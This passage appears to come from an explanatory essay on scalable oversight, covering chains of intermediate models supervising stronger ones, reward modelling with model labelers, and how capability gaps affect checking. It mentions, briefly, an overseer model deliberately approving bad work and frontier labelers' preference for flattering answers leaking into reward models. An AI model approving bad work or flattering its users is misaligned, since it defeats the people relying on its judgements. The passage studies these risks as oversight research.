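A developer often has suitable intermediate models already, such as last year's release, and people may find it easier to check a slightly stronger model than a far stronger one. In both the chess experiment and the Elo calculation, oversight across several small capability gaps worked better than oversight across one large gap. A chain helps only if oversight gets much worse as the gap widens and the overseer has an advantage over a model of equal ability. That advantage is plausible when answers are easier to check than to write.

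The case for oversight chains is weakest in reward modelling. In the one direct trial, Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models brought no improvement, though they describe the trial as preliminary. An intermediate model also can't recover what people want if the first labels left it out. Models from one developer often share training data and may share blind spots, in which case later models in the chain won't correct earlier mistakes. A longer chain also has more places where a serious failure can occur, such as an overseer deliberately approving bad work.

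The original supervisor can reduce some of these problems by directly checking a sample of the last model's judgements, instead of relying on each model's agreement with its neighbour. In the ten-link example, checking 200 pairs would easily reveal the drop to 67%. Training can also draw on earlier links in the chain. Image classifiers at the end of a chain improved when they learned from every earlier model as well as the nearest one, and a reward model could likewise train on some human labels as well as the last labeler's. In earlier experiments, weak labelers made useful preference data partly because they had trained on human labels from the same source.

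### What a wider gap would change

In downward supervision, a wider gap makes labels more accurate, but more of them may be too hard for the small model to learn. The developer controls both the labeler and the reward model, so if a test on trusted pairs shows that a new labeler makes the reward model worse, the developer can go back to the old labeler, pay for a larger reward model, or have the new labeler score answers directly.

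In upward supervision, people can't go back to an easier student without giving up the stronger model. They also can't measure the problem with PGR if nobody can supply correct labels, which may be the case on the hardest tasks. The capability gap matters less where a program can check the answers, since weak teachers have already helped students far surpass them. It matters most for judgements that only a human opinion can check, such as whether a long report is misleading.

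Replacing a frontier labeler with a stronger one widens the capability gap between the labeler and the people who check it, and between the labeler and the small reward model trained on its labels. People find the new labeler harder to check, and the reward model may find its labels harder to learn. A labeling mistake reaches the reward model if people rarely notice it and a small model can easily learn it. The frontier models' preference for flattering answers could be such a mistake, since each label looks reasonable by itself and flattery is easy for a small model to detect. Developers can look for other such mistakes by testing which simple features predict a new labeler's choices, then having people judge pairs of answers that differ only in those features.
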